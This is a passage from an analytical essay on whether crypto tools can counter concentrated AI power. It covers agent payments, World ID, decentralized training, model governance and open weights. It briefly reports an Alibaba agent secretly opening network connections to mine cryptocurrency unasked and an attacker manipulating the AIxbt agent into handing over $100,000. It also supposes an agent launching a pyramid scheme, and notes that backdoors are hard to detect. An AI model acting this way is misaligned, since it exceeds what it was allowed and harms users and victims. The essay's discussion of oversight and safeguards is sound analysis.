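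They do grant that blockchains are more neutral and harder to censor. A blockchain can treat an agent's payment just like a person's, and no single company can suppress it. This is the property that matters most to Kominers's case about power. But nearly all x402 payments use a currency that its issuer can freeze, so agents currently get much less of this protection than the technology could provide.

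### Harder to block, harder to stop

The ability to block a payment can also be useful. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that letting agents use money that nobody controls creates new kinds of harm. Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, so the two works are not independent criticisms.

Marino and Juels list several mishaps. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone $450,000 in crypto instead of the intended $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into handing over $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do.

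Marino and Juels worry more about an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. A bank could freeze an ordinary fraudster's account, but the contract would keep running, investigators might not be able to tell who was behind it, and victims would have little chance of getting their money back. Authorities could still act where people exchange crypto for ordinary money, or ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze funds, but an agent could learn to avoid both. They recommend testing agents for these abilities before release and building kill switches into the contracts agents create.

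This is a serious problem for the argument that removing gatekeepers makes AI safer for society. Circle's power to freeze USDC is a weakness if the concern is a company shutting out a competitor's agent, but a safeguard if the agent is stealing. Spending limits set by the user help with honest mistakes, but not when the user is the criminal.

Some people think blockchains can help supervise agents instead. For *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, an October column in Fortune, Roberts (2026) interviewed Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society. She told him that AI developers regard anyone who mentions blockchain as "a total loser", which Roberts finds understandable given the crypto industry's history of scams. Wang's group proposes "proof of control", under which agents would have to prove that they are authorized to do what they are doing and could not falsify their own logs.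 In her view, the alternatives are trusting the AI companies to contain their agents or trusting an outside evaluator to watch them.

The proposal has support from outside crypto. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the technology writer Clay Shirky are advisers, and the Linux Foundation hosts the first version of the standard. Roberts edits Fortune's crypto coverage and admits that he can't judge which technical solution is best. Reliable logs would help investigators work out what went wrong, and checking authorization could stop an agent from going beyond its task. Neither would catch an agent that does something harmful with valid permission, as the tricked shopping agent did.

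### Proof of personhood

Even with perfect records of what agents do, a website could not determine whether a new account belongs to a person. Jay Drain Jr. and Kominers address this in their item on proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a unique human, ideally without revealing which one. They object to leaving this to a central issuer, which could revoke people's access, charge them fees or help others spy on them. With a decentralized system, people would hold their own IDs, and any website could accept those IDs without asking permission.

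Their main example is World ID. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb and gives each person a unique code, which they keep on their phone. A later post, a16z crypto's *AI needs crypto*, argues that getting one World ID is fairly easy but getting a second is "almost impossible". This makes it expensive for one person to run thousands of fake accounts. But World ID doesn't prevent people from selling or lending their IDs, or from letting an AI agent use the account after they have proved they are human.

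Drain and Kominers named adoption as the main challenge, and it still is. Gil (2026), in *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup*, reports that World had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, under 2% of its goal of a billion. Tinder, Zoom and DocuSign have added ways to use World ID. But people have to travel to have their eyes scanned, and several countries have temporarily banned the technology or opened investigations into it.

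In June 2026 Tools for Humanity, which had employed more than 500 people, told staff that it was cutting some jobs. Several senior executives had already left that year, including the heads of security and of legal and privacy matters. In July the World Foundation, the nonprofit associated with the project, raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organizations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

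The layoffs matter because World ID still depends heavily on Tools for Humanity. Keeping the ID on one's own phone helps people who already have an ID, but newcomers need an Orb. Whoever makes the Orbs and decides where to put them has a large say in who can join. McConvey (2026), in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, reports that World has opened up some of its software, most recently a toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs of facts such as one's age, which lets other developers build on the proofs. Ending the dependence on Tools for Humanity would also require that independent manufacturers be able to make Orbs whose scans the network accepts without the company's approval.

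It is also an odd company to rely on as a check on concentrated AI power, since Sam Altman, who co-founded it, runs OpenAI.

Competition between issuers would not easily solve this. Drain and Kominers expect World ID and similar systems to benefit from network effects, which Catalini and Kominers blame for concentration among online platforms. Proof of personhood also pushes towards a single issuer, because if a website accepts IDs from five issuers that don't compare records, one person can open five accounts. The issuers could prevent this by checking new applicants against a shared database, but somebody would have to run it and decide which issuers could use it.

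## Compute and control of the models

Even with portable memory, open payment standards and proof of personhood, whoever trained an AI model still controls it. This matters more if a few companies are gaining control of AI. Economists disagree about whether that is happening, partly because they are looking at different markets.

### Is control concentrating?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes central control more efficient. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because so much useful knowledge is local. A café manager, for example, knows the neighborhood's tastes but cannot easily pass that knowledge to headquarters. AI weakens this argument by turning more local knowledge into data that headquarters can collect, and by letting headquarters process far more of it.

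Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns the local assets, such as cafés, with one whose managers own them. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to invest in them, because they keep something if they fall out with headquarters. But the cafés may be worth more if headquarters runs them together. Once local knowledge can travel, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

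N is the number of managers, who are all alike in the model, and K is the number of cafés headquarters can keep track of. λ is how many times more valuable an investment becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of the investment's value that a manager could get without headquarters.

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.3, if headquarters can keep track of only 50, coordination has to make investments more than 2.6 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership wins. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, about 1.3 times is enough.

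Their evidence comes mostly from American industry before generative AI. The four largest firms' share of US retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and similar measures across the private sector have risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Other research they cite links the rise to spending on information technology. These figures cover companies that use technology, so they are weak evidence about the companies that build AI models. A café chain could centralize all its decisions and still choose among a dozen competing AI suppliers.

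AI could also make its users more independent. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has hard-to-transfer knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI gives a café owner that knowledge, the owner may not need the franchise.

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) finds that the market for AI models is still open to competition. It examines three forces that helped earlier online platforms become dominant. Network effects are weak, because a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person when others use it. Companies have struggled to use conversations to improve their models the way search engines used searches to improve their results. AI companies also charge for their better models, so a newcomer can undercut them, which it couldn't do if those models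 were free.

They also surveyed organizations in May 2025 through the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital research. Of the 281 respondents to the question about models, 80% said their organization used more than one, and 38% said four or more. But only 0.5% of the people on the list took part, and they may well have been more enthusiastic about AI than most. The researchers disclose that Farronato joined an Anthropic advisory council after the data were collected, and that the other three have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on antitrust.

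The market looks less open closer to the hardware. Asoni and colleagues count about 1,600 companies making AI applications, 85 developing models, 30 renting out computing power, 20 designing chips and 5 manufacturing them. These counts don't measure market share, so one of the 85 developers could have most of the sales. The OECD's more recent *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that companies adopting older kinds of AI did not gain significant market power, but that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is.

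If Asoni and colleagues are right, the mechanism that Catalini and Kominers proposed in 2022 is less useful in AI than in social media, because it acts on network effects, which are weak in AI. Concentration in AI is mainly in chips and computing power, where scale matters most.

### A market for idle chips

In an item in a16z crypto's 2025 post, Guy Wuollet argues that AI's growth depends increasingly on energy and chips, and that decentralized physical infrastructure networks (DePIN) could supply more of both. A DePIN pays many owners in tokens for the use of their hardware. Gaming PCs and data centers with spare capacity could join an open market, which should make computing cheaper because the chips would otherwise sit idle. This market would also give developers an alternative if the large cloud companies refused to serve them.

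Kominers does not make this argument in his own items, and contributing to the same post doesn't amount to endorsing it.

In late 2025, one network, Theta, offered Nvidia chips for 50–70% less than usual, and another, Akash, reported average savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud. But Allen and colleagues warn that hourly chip prices can be misleading because they leave out how much work a chip does in an hour. If a network charges 70% less per hour but slow connections make a job take four times as long, the job costs 20% more.

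### Why training is different

Whether the connections between machines slow a job down depends mainly on whether it trains a model or runs an existing one. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in training, each chip processes a batch of data, computes a small improvement to the model and shares it with the other chips, often several times a second. With the usual methods, every machine has to wait for the slowest one.

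Suppose a model has 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each update to a parameter takes two bytes. One full set of updates is then 144 gigabytes. Sending it would take 3 hours and 12 minutes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, but about 3 seconds over a data-center link running at 400 gigabits a second. If training took 100,000 such exchanges, the home user would spend about 36 years uploading.

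Researchers have found ways around much of this. Each machine can make many updates on its own before sharing them, and can compress what it sends. If the home user shared updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, the 36 years would fall to about four and a half days. However, sharing less often and compressing the updates could make the finished model worse.

Memory is a harder limit for gaming PCs to overcome. In the simplest form of shared training, every participant holds a complete copy of the model. A 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, several times what a high-end gaming card can hold, and training needs additional memory. Participants can split a model between them, but then they have to exchange data more often. The people who can contribute most to a large training run are therefore likely to be those who already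 own expensive servers.

Running a finished model is much easier to decentralize than training one. Allen and colleagues note that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, whereas training a large model can take tens of thousands of chips. They think DePIN suits work that can wait, such as summarizing meetings or reviewing documents. They conclude that small jobs are likely to be cheaper on these networks, but that slow, unreliable connections could raise the cost of very large jobs. Nobody has published systematic comparisons that would show which jobs are cheaper on them.

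A customer also needs to know that a stranger's computer ran the right model rather than a cheaper one. One solution is to have the stranger put down a deposit. If someone disputes the result, a smart contract compares the two sides' records of the computation and repeatedly halves the disputed stretch until one step is left. It then checks that step itself, and whoever got it wrong loses the deposit. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two computers may get different results even if both ran the right model. Some newer systems accept small discrepancies, and others make the chips calculate in the same order.

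### The largest model trained over the internet

The best evidence for decentralized training is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a report on a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could take part, and machines joined and left during the run. A blockchain coordinated the participants and managed their rewards, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the training method. As of August 2026, Allen and colleagues knew of no larger model trained on a DePIN.

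The model performed about as well as models of similar size trained in data centers, though one of those was Meta's Llama 2, which came out in 2023. The Covenant report doesn't compare the run's use of chips and communication with that of training in a single data center, so the run shows that the method works but not that it saves money.

It was also small by the standards of leading models. Training it on about one trillion tokens (pieces of text) would have taken roughly 4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. AI companies rarely publish such figures, but outside estimates for Grok 4, xAI's leading model in mid-2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶, more than a thousand times as much.

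The gap may narrow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized training has been growing about 20-fold a year, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite growth of four to five times a year for leading models. At those rates, closing a thousandfold gap would take about five years. Epoch AI thinks frontier training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

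Large companies can use the same methods. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketched a training run spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometers, and Nvidia has already trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers. If these methods help companies find electricity in more places, they could strengthen the current leaders as well as their challengers.

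Open development doesn't require a blockchain either. Marin, a project that began at Stanford, is training a 535-billion-parameter model and publishing its code, data recipes and failed experiments as it goes. The run will take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations on 11 Nvidia systems, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is about six times as many as Covenant-72B used. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Anyone can follow the project, but it still relies on a donor whose fortune comes from the leading supplier of AI chips. A DePIN would at least spread that dependence over many owners.

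### Who decides how a model behaves

Spreading out the hardware doesn't settle who chooses the training data or decides what the model should refuse to do. In April 2026, a16z crypto considered a community that votes on policies but relies on an AI system to carry them out. The firm conceded that the votes mean little if one company can update the model or override its decisions, since "whoever controls the model ultimately controls the outcome". The same problem arises if people have AI delegates vote for them.

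The firm asks for cryptographic guarantees of what data and training produced a model, what instructions an agent is following, and what the agent has done. It also asks for a cryptographic guarantee that the provider cannot change the agent once it is in use. It calls governing AI an infrastructure challenge rather than a policy one.

Allen and colleagues find that community governance doesn't need a blockchain. They think the public could give useful input on a model's values, though not on technical choices such as how many layers it has. In Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment involving Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. A model trained on the results showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set of principles. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have supported similar work, but no major company has meaningfully adopted it. Allen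 and colleagues see little commercial reason for companies to give up control. They add that companies with unusual structures meant to protect the public have still come under pressure from the investors and suppliers they depend on, including those that provide computing power.

A blockchain could add enforcement. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that governs itself by voting through smart contracts, and a vote can change the group's software or spend its money automatically. An AI model runs outside the blockchain, so a vote cannot change it directly. Developers could instead put down a deposit that they would lose unless they proved they had trained the model as the voters wanted. But methods for proving how someone trained a model fall far short of what a leading model would require. Allen and colleagues therefore call governance enforced by a blockchain coherent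 as a long-term vision but technically premature.

The usual practice of weighting votes by tokens also concentrates power. Under quadratic voting, a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes and someone with 100 gets 10. But if the large holder splits their tokens evenly among 100 fake accounts, each account gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. The system makes things worse unless it can detect that the accounts belong to one person, which brings back the difficulties with proof of personhood.

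The four guarantees would also show less about a model than the firm suggests. Allen and colleagues write that blockchains "make transactions transparent, not reasoning". Knowing exactly what data went into a model isn't enough to work out how it would behave, because the training procedure matters too. Retraining the model as a check usually wouldn't reproduce it, since training involves some randomness. There is also no generally reliable way to find a backdoor (a hidden behavior planted in a model), even with full access to the model's parameters.

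Guarantees about an agent's instructions and actions are more practical, because secure processors and permanent logs can supply much of the evidence. The simplest way to stop a provider from changing a model is for the user to have a copy.

### Open weights

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them. The developer can stop releasing new versions but cannot withdraw or alter copies that people already have. A blockchain can help in a small way by recording a hash of the official file, so that users can check that their copy is genuine.

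Open weights also put pressure on prices, since many companies can host the same model. Asoni and colleagues write that DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a model in January 2025 that was reportedly as capable as GPT-4 and cost a tenth as much to train. Later that month, US technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value in a single day. Wuollet's proposal is most convincing when combined with open-weight models. A DePIN that can run a leading model released by somebody else can be useful without training its own, including to customers whom the large cloud companies turn away.

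The main objection is safety. A company can watch how people use a model on its own servers and cut off someone planning a cyberattack. Once it has released the weights, it can do neither, and users can train away the model's safeguards. Goldfarb, who is generally hopeful about decentralization, accepts that wide access to AI also means wide access to dangerous tools, including help with advanced weapons. Decentralized training would take away another means of control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can currently oversee AI through large data centers, which are easy to detect and belong to a few companies.

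Supporters of openness reply that secrecy is also dangerous. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways a company might not allow, and both defenders and attackers can use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that companies with concentrated economic power can lobby more effectively, and that those whose AI also filters what people read can influence politics more directly.

This is a good argument against keeping every model closed, but a release is still irreversible, which matters more as models become more capable. Catalini expects open models to remain somewhat behind the leaders. While they do, society has some time to learn from closed models which abilities are dangerous and to prepare for open models that have them, though a shorter delay gives less protection.

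### Competition policy

Open weights do little about the shortage of chips or deals between cloud companies and AI developers. Competition authorities can block mergers, separate businesses or require a company to deal with its rivals. They can also intervene in how AI products reach users. Italy's competition authority, for example, has opened proceedings over Meta's decision to build its AI assistant into WhatsApp, according to a white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research center. A rival with an equally good model might struggle to reach WhatsApp's users, and cheaper computing power wouldn't solve that.

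Harmful deals are hard to tell from useful ones. Asoni and colleagues found that six large technology companies made 88 acquisitions between 2015 and 2025, compared with 102 by all the other chip, computing and model companies they examined. Buying companies elsewhere in the supply chain can keep competitors out. But a partnership with a cloud company can give a young AI developer more computing power than it could afford at market prices, and Nvidia's partnerships with smaller cloud companies have created competition for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

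Competition policy also has a narrower aim than Wuollet or a16z crypto. It is meant to give customers several companies to choose from, which limits what any one of them can charge or demand. It doesn't give users a vote on how a model behaves, and five competing companies might all refuse the same customer. But an authority can correct a bad decision later, while nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.
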